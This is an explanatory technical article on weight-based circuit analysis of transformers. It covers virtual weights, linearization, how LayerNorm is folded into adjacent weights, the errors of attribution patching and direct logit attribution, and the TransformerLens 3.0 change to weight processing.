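# Linearizing transformers for weight-based circuit analysis

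## What does the product of two weight matrices say about a transformer, and what stands in the way?

A transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all current large language models. Text enters it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the model then produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for what comes next. Training, not a programmer, sets the model's weights, which are the numbers in its matrices, so nobody knows beforehand how a model arrives at a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by breaking the network into components and working out what each one contributes. They call a set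 of components that jointly produce some behaviour a circuit.

Evidence about circuits can come from a model's weights or from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when it runs on some text. The weights stay the same for every input, but activations change with the text, and a component that does one thing on a thousand prompts may do another on the next. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) compare the goal of weight-based analysis, a description of the computation that holds in every context, to reading a computer program.

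Matrix algebra gives simple answers only about linear functions, and a transformer is not linear. In a linear function, doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Linearizing a transformer means replacing its nonlinear operations with linear or affine ones (linear plus a constant) that match them exactly on one input or approximately on many.

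### The residual stream and virtual weights

The picture that makes weight products interesting comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream. Layers alternate between two types. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one, while an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. The stream that reaches layer $\ell$ at position $i$ is therefore a running sum:

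$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\text{emb}(t_i)$ is the vector for the token, $\text{pos}(i)$ is a vector for its position (some models don't add this term to the stream), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component $c$ has added. The sum is exact, so any layer's input splits into contributions from identifiable earlier components, as Wang (2026) points out in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that is the field's usual test subject, these vectors have 768 entries.

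In the field's vocabulary a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with an input matrix $W_{in}$, and "writes" to it by multiplying its internal activations $a$ with an output matrix $W_{out}$ and adding the result. Suppose an earlier layer writes $W_{out}a$ and a later layer reads the stream, which also holds everything else, $x_{rest}$:

$$W_{in}(x_{rest} + W_{out}a) = W_{in}x_{rest} + (W_{in}W_{out})\,a$$

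Elhage and colleagues named the product $W_{in}W_{out}$ the virtual weights between the two layers. It acts like a direct connection from one layer to the other, however many layers lie between them.

A stream with three dimensions is enough to see it work. Let the earlier layer have two neurons, A and B, and the later layer two neurons, C and D:

$$W_{out}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{in}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{in}W_{out}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

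Neuron A writes in the direction (1, 0, 1) and C reads in the same direction, so the virtual weight from A to C is 2. Neuron B writes only to the second dimension, which C does not read, so the weight from B to C is 0. If A has activation 3 and B has activation 1, the earlier layer adds (3, 2, 3) to the stream. C then receives 3 + 3 = 6 and D receives 2 − 3 = −1. The product of the weight matrices gives the same numbers directly: 2·3 + 0·1 = 6 and −1·3 + 2·1 = −1. A and B add these amounts regardless of what else is in the stream.

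The product is also easier to interpret than its two factors. The coordinates of the residual stream have no inherent meaning, because rotating the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. A single entry of $W_{out}$ is therefore hard to interpret. In the product $W_{in}W_{out}$ the rotation cancels, and each entry links one neuron to another.

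Now put a layer between the two, and let it be linear: it reads the stream $x$ and adds $Mx$. The whole connection from the earlier to the later layer becomes

$$W_{in}(I+M)W_{out} = W_{in}W_{out} + W_{in}MW_{out}$$

If $M$ copies the second dimension into the first, neuron B, whose virtual weight to C was 0, reaches C with strength 2 through the middle layer. The virtual weight is therefore only the direct part of the connection. When the layers in between are linear, the complete connection is a finite sum of matrix products, one for each route through those layers. This sum is the same for every input, so it needs to be computed only once.

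### LayerNorm, softmax and the activation function

Unlike $M$, real layers are nonlinear. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes this limit using a graph in which a virtual weight covers only the path through the residual stream from one component's write to another's read. The nonlinear operations are inside those components. There are three such operations, and the toy model shows how each one affects the interpretation of $M$.

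Each time a layer reads from the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned rescaling and a learned constant. The division is the obstacle, because the divisor depends on everything in the stream. The simplest version only divides by the vector's length. With (3, 2, 3) in the stream, the length is 4.69 and C receives 6/4.69 = 1.28. If an unrelated component adds 10 to the second dimension, which C does not read, the length rises to 12.73 and C's input falls to 0.47, even though C's direction and the virtual weight from A to C have not changed.

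An attention head computes a score for every available position. The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. Suppose the middle layer is a head that copies the second dimension from an earlier position, and that only two positions compete. If their scores are 2 and 0 on one input, the first position gets a weight of 0.88; if they are −2 and 0 on another, it gets 0.12. B's route to C through this head is therefore about seven times as strong on the first input as on the second, even though the weight matrices are the same.

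The last obstacle is the MLP activation function, a fixed function that each neuron applies to its input. ReLU, for instance, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the middle layer is a ReLU neuron that copies the second dimension into the first. When B writes 2 to the second dimension, the neuron is active and C receives the extra 2. But if another component has already written −5 there, the total is −3, the neuron outputs zero, and B has no effect on C through this neuron.

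### What the 2021 framework left out

Elhage and colleagues avoided these obstacles mainly by studying transformers of zero, one and two layers with attention but no MLPs. They concede that this is a very substantial simplification. By their count, MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the activation function (GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU) prevents the kind of linearization that works for attention.

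They regarded two other omissions as superficial. They dropped biases, the constants that layers add, because a model can imitate them with an extra stream dimension that always equals one. They also ignored LayerNorm, saying it merges into the adjacent weight matrices "up to a variable scaling". Subtracting the average is linear, and the learned rescaling and constant are affine, so these steps can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. Only the division remains, which scales the whole vector by a single number.

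That leaves the softmax. For it they used a trick: run the model once, record the attention patterns, and hold them at the recorded values. Freezing the patterns makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, and a one-layer model then expands into a sum of end-to-end paths:

$$T = \text{Id}\otimes W_UW_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right)$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits. $A^h$ is the frozen attention pattern of head $h$, and $W_{OV}^h$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the left factor mixes positions while the right factor acts on each position's vector. The path $W_UW_E$ skips every layer, so it has no access to earlier text and can only encode which tokens tend to follow the current one, such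 as "Obama" after "Barack". A zero-layer model consists of this product alone.

LayerNorm's variable scaling matters more than the paper's main text suggests. According to the appendix, paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare because each path picks up its own scaling factors. Whether LayerNorm can be left out depends on how much those factors change from input to input, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

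Even on an exactly linear path, a virtual weight shows only a possible influence. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer without normalization, so the direct path from input token to logits is exactly a fixed product of matrices. The largest virtual weight on that path from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. They attribute this to the model packing many connections into a narrow residual stream, which creates some weights as side effects that other paths reliably outweigh. Wang similarly distinguishes the connections a model's weights allow from how much the model uses them on actual text.

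### Local and fixed linear maps

When an operation can't easily be folded into the matrix product but shouldn't be left out, we can use its Jacobian instead, which is the matrix of its derivatives. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which output $j$ changes as input $k$ changes. A linear function's Jacobian is the function's own matrix at every input, while a nonlinear function's Jacobian depends on the input.

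An MLP layer shows where the dependence enters. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), which brings methods from control theory to neural networks, gives the Jacobian of a single layer as $DW$, where $W$ is the weight matrix and $D$ a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function at each neuron's current input. Adding the output matrix and the residual connection of a transformer, one gets

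$$J = I + W_{out}\,D(x)\,W_{in}$$

Unlike the linear layer $I+M$ above, this layer contains one matrix that depends on the input, $D(x)$. For ReLU, $D(x)$ has a one for each active neuron and zeros elsewhere. The matrices on either side of $D(x)$ are constant, and we can read them from the weights.

A local linear map, such as this Jacobian, is computed for a particular input and is valid at or near it, whereas a fixed linear map is the same for every input. Virtual weights are a fixed map taken from the weights. Averaging local maps also gives a fixed map. For example, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) defines the Jacobian lens as the mean of the derivatives over many prompts and positions. A local map can be exact, but it must be recomputed for every input, and what it shows about one sentence may not hold for the next. A fixed map provides an input-independent description,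 which is the goal of weight-based analysis, but it may be badly wrong on any given input.

### Reproducing an output and predicting a change

A second distinction is between a linear map that reproduces what the model computed on one input and one that predicts how the output changes when the input does. A map that does one well may not do the other well, as a one-line example shows.

A unit that multiplies its input by itself, $f(x) = x \cdot x$, can be linearized at $x = 3$ in at least three ways. Freezing one of the factors at 3 gives $3x$. Using the derivative, which is 6 at this point, gives $6x$. Adding the constant that makes this map equal $f$ at $x = 3$ gives $6x - 9$.

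| Map at $x=3$ | Output at 3 | Predicted change from 3 to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True function, $x^2$ | 9 | 0.61 |
| One factor frozen, $3x$ | 9 | 0.30 |
| Derivative, $6x$ | 18 | 0.60 |
| Derivative with constant, $6x-9$ | 9 | 0.60 |

The frozen map gives the exact output but only about half the change in output when the input changes. The derivative predicts that change almost correctly, but applying it to the input gives twice the correct output. Adding the constant −9 corrects the output, but the constant doesn't belong to any input, which is a problem if the aim is to divide the output among the inputs.

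The same thing happens in full-sized language models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, tested open models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Golden froze the nonlinear factor in every normalization layer, activation function and attention softmax at its value on one prompt. This leaves one matrix for each input token, and Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and summing the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ at 32-bit precision. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output this way. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian matches the model only at the exact input it was computed for, not at nearby inputs.

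Normalization is the extreme case of the difference between the frozen map and the Jacobian. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and freezing the divisor at 5 reproduces this exactly. Doubling the vector leaves the true output unchanged, because the length doubles too, but it doubles the output of the frozen map. The true derivative in the direction of the input is therefore zero, so the Jacobian multiplied by the input gives the zero vector. The exception is a ReLU network without biases, where the frozen map and the Jacobian are the same matrix because the slope of an active ReLU neuron is constant. Golden's method grew out of work on image networks of that kind.

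A linear map that reproduces the model's output on a given input is enough to divide that output among the input tokens. Golden uses such a map this way for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", where its main output directions correspond to candidate next words such as "most" and "one". But a claim that a component drives a behaviour is about what would happen if the component were different, and matching the output on the unchanged input to one part in a million is no evidence for that.

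### Ablation, activation patching and attribution patching

Claims of that second kind require an experiment on the real model, with all its nonlinear operations in place. In the crudest such experiment, ablation, a researcher replaces a component's activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, runs the rest of the model, and records the effect on the output.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting, say, one MLP's output with the saved version, and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" toward "Paris". The patch changes only what differs between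 the two prompts, whereas ablating the MLP would disturb everything it does, including anything related to English or grammar. Path patching, a refinement, lets the change reach only one later component, which makes it the closest experimental counterpart to a virtual weight.

In symbols, let $a$ be the activation, $\delta$ the difference between the two versions, and $M$ some score taken from the output, such as the difference between two logits. The effect of the patch is

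$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

Most of the errors that matter for linear approximations are gaps between a predicted $\Delta$ and the measured one.

Activation patching can understate a component's contribution. In some models, when one attention head is disabled, a backup head takes over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so a patch shows only the remaining 30% of the original head's contribution. A linear estimate that holds later components fixed would report the full contribution, and the two would disagree even if both were calculated correctly. The direction of the patch also matters. If an output needs two components together, restoring only one in a corrupted run achieves nothing, whereas corrupting one in a clean run breaks the behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023)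 found that the choice of score and corrupted prompt can also change the conclusions. Activation patching is the best reference available, but an error measured against it applies only to one set of prompts and one score.

It is also slow, with a separate run for every component and every prompt. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a derivative:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

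Attribution patching estimates the effect a patch would have if the rest of the network were linear around the current input. *AtP* (2024), a paper on refining the method, reports that it takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. The method uses a local linear map through all the remaining layers, so its errors give an early idea of how far such maps can be trusted.

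The accuracy of attribution patching varies widely. In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak correlation between the estimates and the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested fourteen combinations of model and task and looked at the five components with the largest true effects in each. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, was 7% in the best combination and 69% in the worst. The leading term of the error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, so doubling the size of a patch roughly quadruples the error. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers downstream of the patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own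 activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that determines the error ($r = 0.04$), so one cannot judge a linear estimate by inspecting the component alone. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components account for 80% of the total error in GPT-2.

Attribution patching's error on a single component can be large enough to change a circuit. On a standard task in which GPT-2 has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", Zhang and Wang found one head that ranked 7th by measured effect and 27th by attribution patching. Elhage and colleagues had already described one possible cause of such errors. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, its softmax is saturated and the derivative is close to zero. With two competing positions and scores of 10 and 0, the first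 gets a weight of 0.99995. A patch that lowers its score to −10 moves nearly all the attention to the other position, but the shift estimated from the derivative is less than a thousandth.

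## How is LayerNorm folded into the neighbouring weights?

LayerNorm is the easiest of a transformer's three nonlinear operations to deal with, because everything in it except the division folds into the neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes.

### The algebra

For a residual stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

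where $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma(x)$ their standard deviation, $\mathbf{1}$ the vector of all ones, and $\odot$ entry-by-entry multiplication. The learned rescaling $\gamma$ and the learned constant $\beta$ are vectors with $d$ entries that stay the same for every input. The LayerNorm scale $\sigma(x)$ does not.

Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, with the matrix

$$P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad Px = x-\mu(x)\mathbf{1}$$

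$P$ is a projection. It deletes the part of $x$ that lies along the all-ones direction and keeps everything perpendicular to it, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is a matrix multiplication too, by the diagonal matrix $\text{diag}(\gamma)$. A layer that reads the stream with a matrix $W$ and a bias $b$ therefore computes

$$W\,\text{LN}(x)+b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\underbrace{W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,P}_{\text{folded weights}}\,x \;+\; \underbrace{b+W\beta}_{\text{folded bias}}$$

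The division by $\sigma(x)$ can move to the front because multiplying by a scalar commutes with every matrix in the product, which leaves $1/\sigma(x)$ as the only factor that depends on the input.

Let $x = (3, 0, -3)$, $\gamma = (1, 2, 1)$, $\beta = 0$ and let $W = (1, 1, 0)$ be a single reading row. The mean of $x$ is 0 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. LayerNorm normalizes $x$ to (1.22, 0, −1.22), and rescaling by $\gamma$ changes nothing because the middle entry is 0. Applying $W$ then gives 1.22 + 0 = 1.22. Folding instead multiplies $W$ by $\gamma$ to get (1, 2, 0), then subtracts that row's mean to get (0, 1, −1). Applying this folded row to the raw $x$ gives 3, and dividing by 2.45 again gives 1.22. Adding 2 to every entry of $x$ makes it (5, 2, −1), and the folded row still gives 2 + 1 = 3. A nonzero $\beta$ would add the same constant $W\beta$ to both results.

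Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) write out this derivation in full in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They keep a simplified LayerNorm that only centers and divides. The folded weights then center again, which changes nothing because $PP = P$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) instead holds $\sigma$ constant from the start and includes $1/\sigma$ in the folded matrix. This combines folding with freezing, so the resulting matrix applies only to one input at one position.

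Elhage and colleagues explain that batch normalization, an older alternative, folds completely into the neighbouring weights because its mean and variance are fixed after training. They suggest training transformers with it for that reason. They also point out that in the first attention layer one can apply LayerNorm to each token's embedding in advance and then ignore it. This works in their models because the stream at that point holds only the token's embedding, so each token has one scale. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to the stream, so it would need one scale for each combination of token and position.

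Everywhere else the factor $1/\sigma(x)$ remains. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* that normalizing a layer's input only rescales all the earlier components' contributions at a token by a common positive factor. If one head's output pushes a neuron up twice as strongly as another's pushes it down, changing $\sigma$ affects neither the signs nor the ratio. As Wang notes, the ranking of connections into a fixed reader therefore doesn't depend on the scale, though the strength of each connection does.

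### Three companion steps

Researchers usually apply three more simplifications along with folding. All of them leave the output probabilities exactly as they were.

The first is to center the weights that write to the stream, including the embedding matrix and any position vectors. Every later layer starts by applying $P$, which discards whatever was written along the all-ones direction. Writing along that direction doesn't change the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ either, so one can replace $W_{out}$ with $PW_{out}$ and the bias $b_{out}$ with $Pb_{out}$. In Wang's account, the stored weights then contain only what later layers could read, and their norms no longer include the part that has no effect. For example, suppose two neurons write (11, 10, 9) and (9, 10, 11). The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.99, but after centering they are (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which are exact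 opposites.

Centering the unembedding is a different operation. It takes the average over the vocabulary, not over the entries of the stream, and subtracts it from every token's unembedding vector. This lowers all the logits at a position by the same amount. The final softmax turns logits into probabilities, and a shared shift cancels there:

$$\frac{e^{z_i-c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j-c}} = \frac{e^{-c}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{-c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

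Centering changes logits of 5, 4 and 3 to 1, 0 and −1 and leaves the probabilities at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It makes the weights easier to interpret. A component that raises every logit equally has no effect on the prediction, but in the uncentered weights it appears to promote whichever token one examines. The documentation of the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module in TransformerLens, an open-source library for loading and inspecting language models, gives this as the reason for centering.

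The third step removes the value bias $b_V$, a constant that an attention head adds to the vector it takes from each position. The head's attention weights sum to one, so averaging over positions leaves this constant unchanged, and the head always adds $W_Ob_V$ to the residual stream whatever the text is. We can therefore set $b_V$ to zero and add the sum of these constants over all heads to the layer's output bias. This also moves the $\beta$ that folding had put into the value bias.

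Query and key biases can't move this way. The attention score is the product of a query and a key, so a constant in the query multiplies the key and makes some positions score higher than others, depending on their content. Folding $\beta$ into the query bias keeps the scores exact, but an analysis that uses only the weight products omits this effect.

### RMSNorm, output normalization and parallel layers

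The formulas above apply to GPT-2 and other models with standard LayerNorm. Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm, which divides $x$ by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies by $\gamma$, without subtracting the mean or adding a $\beta$. The folded weights are then $W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$, and the bias doesn't change.

With RMSNorm, centering would change the model. For the same $\gamma$ and $W$ as before, RMSNorm gives 1.22 for $x = (3, 0, -3)$ but 9/3.16 = 2.85 for (5, 2, −1), where the centered row (0, 1, −1) would give 0.95. In an RMSNorm model the all-ones direction carries information like any other direction and also counts toward the scale, so both the reading and the writing weights must keep it. The TransformerLens folding function has switches for centering and for bias folding, and its documentation says to turn both off for RMSNorm. Centering the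 unembedding remains safe because it relies on the softmax, not on the normalization.

Some models normalize what a layer writes. Gemma 2 does this in addition to normalizing the input, and OLMo 2 does it instead. Write $\rho$ for the root mean square of the layer's output vector and $\gamma'$ for the output norm's rescaling. The layer then adds

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{diag}(\gamma')\,W_{out}\,a$$

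to the stream. The rescaling folds into the writing matrix just as $\gamma$ folds into the reading matrix, but there is now a scale on the writing side as well. If a neuron writes (3, 0, 0) and nothing else in its layer is active, $\rho$ is 1.73 and the stream receives 1.73 in the first dimension. When a second neuron in the same layer writes (0, 4, 0), $\rho$ rises to 2.89 and the first neuron's contribution falls to 1.04. Because each layer has its own $\rho$, the result that all contributions share one factor no longer holds between layers, and a head in layer 3 may contribute more than a head in layer 5 on one input and less on another, even if both produce the same vectors before normalization. In a Gemma-style model a virtual weight thus has two variable scales, where GPT-2 has one. BERT, an older type of model, normalizes the stream itself after each addition, so an early contribution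 passes through every normalization on its way to a late layer and there is no plain running sum left to split up.

In GPT-2, each block runs attention first, so the MLP's input already includes the heads' output. In the Pythia models, a family of open models made for research, attention and the MLP take the same input in parallel and then both add their output to the stream. Each one's LayerNorm still folds into its own weights as usual, but a head can't influence neurons in its own layer, however large the product of their weights. Wang lists 10.2 million possible head–neuron connections, in both directions, for GPT-2 small and 9.73 million for Pythia-160m, which also has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 3,072 neurons per layer. The difference of about 440,000 comes from the pairs of heads and neurons within the same layer.

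### How unfolded weights mislead

The toy model from the previous section, where neurons A and B write to the stream and C and D read from it, had no LayerNorm. Suppose C and D now read through one whose $\gamma$ is all ones, so that only the centering has any effect on the weights. The product changes from its raw form on the left to its folded form on the right:

$$W_{in}W_{out}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-1&2\end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{in}PW_{out}=\begin{pmatrix}0.67&-1.33\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

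Neuron B, whose virtual weight to C was 0, is now connected to C because raising the second dimension raises the mean, which LayerNorm subtracts from the dimensions C reads. This effect is large in three dimensions. In 768 dimensions, centering shifts each entry by only 1/768 of the sum of the entries a component writes, so it matters mostly for components that write heavily along the all-ones direction.

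An uneven $\gamma$ can make the raw weights even more misleading. Suppose two neurons have the perpendicular reading rows (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). If $\gamma = (1, 10, 1)$, the folded rows are (−2.67, 6.33, −3.67) and (4, −7, 3), and their cosine is −0.985. The two neurons are close to opposites because LayerNorm amplifies the one dimension on which they disagree. The raw rows would suggest that the neurons respond to unrelated things. Raw lengths can mislead too: with the same $\gamma$, reading rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have raw lengths of 3 and 1, but their folded lengths are 2.45 and 8.16.

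The model's behaviour doesn't determine how such an amplification is split between $\gamma$ and $W$. Halving one entry of $\gamma$ and doubling the matching column of every matrix that reads through that LayerNorm gives the same model (if $\beta$ is unchanged, the biases must shift by a constant to compensate). This changes the raw weights but not the folded weights, so studies that compare neurons by their weights start by folding. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) both fold LayerNorm and center the writing weights and the unembedding, to remove arbitrary degrees of freedom and give cosine similarities a mean of zero. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) folds LayerNorm in the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It then splits each head's weights into main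 directions, which would be different without folding, and looks for a textual description of each one.

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how far folding changes a ranking in a real model. For every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small they computed the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to estimate how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes. It is the size of the product of the two heads' matrices divided by the sizes of the matrices themselves:

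$$\frac{\|W'W\|_F}{\|W'\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Here $W$ belongs to the earlier head, $W'$ to the later one, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of the three ways a head can read the stream (query, key and value) make a list of 60 connections. When the list was recomputed after folding and centering, only 16 of the original 60 were still on it: 11 of the 20 value connections, 4 of the 20 key connections and 1 of the 20 query connections. Folding and centering did not change the model's predictions.

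Yamagiwa and colleagues take this as a weakness of the composition score. Their own measure, the projection kernel, compares only the subspaces that two heads write to and read from and ignores how large the weights are; 57 of its top 60 connections survived. But the algebra doesn't guarantee this stability. In the example with $\gamma = (1, 10, 1)$, folding turns two perpendicular directions into nearly opposite ones. The kernel ignores sign, so it would jump from 0 to 0.97. Some of its stability must therefore come from the particular weights of GPT-2 small, the only model on which they ran this comparison. The composition score's instability is also no reason to avoid using it on folded weights. Those are the weights that act on the stream, so if the folded and unfolded rankings disagree, the folded one describes the model's connections better.

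### The change in TransformerLens 3.0

For years, most people who analyzed folded weights didn't have to think about the folding, because TransformerLens versions up to 2 applied all four steps by default when loading a pretrained model.

| Option | What it does | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Moves $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the centering into the reading weights and biases | None |
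| `center_writing_weights` | Removes the all-ones direction from the writing weights | None |
| `center_unembed` | Subtracts the vocabulary average from the unembedding | Shifts all logits at a position equally; probabilities unchanged |
| `fold_value_biases` | Moves value biases into the layer's output bias | None |

TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, made weight processing opt-in, according to the maintainer's release announcement (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The old loader, `HookedTransformer`, rebuilt each model in the library's own code. Its replacement, `TransformerBridge`, wraps the original Hugging Face implementation and leaves its weights unchanged. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading restores the former behaviour. The old loader kept working throughout version 3, but Yamagiwa and colleagues report that version 4.0.0 removed it in September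 2026.

Code that relies on folding can now give wrong results without an error message. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new loader exposes a head's query, key, value and output matrices under the same names and in the same shapes as before. A script that multiplies them to get virtual weights will still run with the new loader, but it will multiply raw matrices. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends turning processing on for direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds to a token's logit, because raw weights give wrong attributions. It recommends leaving processing off when the logits have to match Hugging Face's, on the grounds that folding changes the weights. By the algebra above, though, folding doesn't change the logits, while centering the unembedding shifts them.

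In practice, rounding adds small differences. They matter most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token only to the few sub-networks, or experts, that score highest for it, so a small error can send a token to a different expert. For the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral at half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 and recommends skipping the processing or using higher precision.

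Two papers that use the same software can also differ in whether they fold and center the weights. Wang calculated composition scores for GPT-2 small from folded and centered weights, whereas the main results of Yamagiwa and colleagues use the original weights. A pair of heads may rank high in one paper and low in the other solely because of $\gamma$ and the centering.

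## How much error does a constant LayerNorm scale introduce?

After folding, the LayerNorm scale $\sigma(x)$ is the one factor that still depends on the input. Most researchers freeze it at its value on the prompt they are studying, which leaves the model's output on that prompt unchanged. Errors appear when someone uses the frozen model to predict the effect of removing a component, or uses a single constant for every input.

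### Direct logit attribution and the direct effect

The error is easiest to see at the final LayerNorm, because only the unembedding comes after it. Let $r$ be the final residual stream at one position, $c$ the vector that one component added to it, and $w$ the folded unembedding row for one token. The component's direct effect on that token's logit is the logit with the component minus the logit without it, when no later component reacts:

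$$\text{DE}(c)=\frac{w\cdot r}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{w\cdot(r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

Direct logit attribution estimates this by using the scale of the unchanged run in both terms, so that everything except $c$ cancels:

$$\text{DLA}(c)=\frac{w\cdot c}{\sigma(r)}$$

A single run of the model is enough to compute every component's share of the logit, and the shares add up to the logit, apart from a constant bias.

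Treating the LayerNorm scale as constant can give a component the wrong attribution. Suppose the final LayerNorm only divides by the vector's length, the final state is (3, 4), the component wrote (3, 0), and the readout $w$ is (0, 1). The length is 5, so the output is 4/5 = 0.8. The component's attribution is 0 because it wrote nothing in the dimension that $w$ reads. But removing it leaves (0, 4), which has length 4, so the output becomes 4/4 = 1. The direct effect is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, since the component lowered the output by making the vector longer.

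Subtracting one formula from the other gives the error in general:

$$\text{DE}(c)-\text{DLA}(c)=w\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right)$$

In the example this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/4) = −0.2. The error is the push on the logit from all the other components, multiplied by the change in $1/\sigma$. It doesn't include the component's own push, $w\cdot c$, so even a small change of scale can matter. For example, removing a component that has a tenth of the stream's length and is perpendicular to everything else in the stream shortens the stream by only 0.5%. But if the other components contribute 15 to the token's logit at the original scale, removing the component raises their contribution by about 0.076. If the component's own attribution is 0.1, its true direct effect is only 0.024, so the attribution is about four times too large.

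The same formula suggests that the scale error is smaller for the difference between two logits than for a single logit. If the other components give a second token a logit of 13, the error in the difference is about 0.01, because the rescaling changes both logits by nearly the same amount.

### Neurons that act only through the scale

Trained models contain components like the one in the example. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes a group of neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons. Their output vectors are unusually long, but when multiplied by the unembedding, they change every token's logit by nearly the same small amount. Training penalizes long weight vectors, so these neurons presumably lower the model's loss in some way other than through this direct effect on the logits.

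The unembedding matrix explains this. The researchers split the unembedding of GPT-2 small into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. The amplification drops to almost zero around the 755th, so anything a component writes into the last dozen directions barely affects the logits directly. The confidence neurons write almost exclusively there, but their output still adds to the length of the residual stream. When such a neuron fires, the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

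Shrinking all the logits by the same factor lowers the model's confidence without changing its top prediction. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the LayerNorm scale doubles, the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

To test this account, the researchers set a neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens, first with the LayerNorm scale free to change and then with it frozen. (They call the first result the total effect and the second the direct effect, which differs from the terms used here.) For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed greatly, and in some cases the effect with the scale frozen was only a small fraction of the effect with it free. The researchers found similar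 neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

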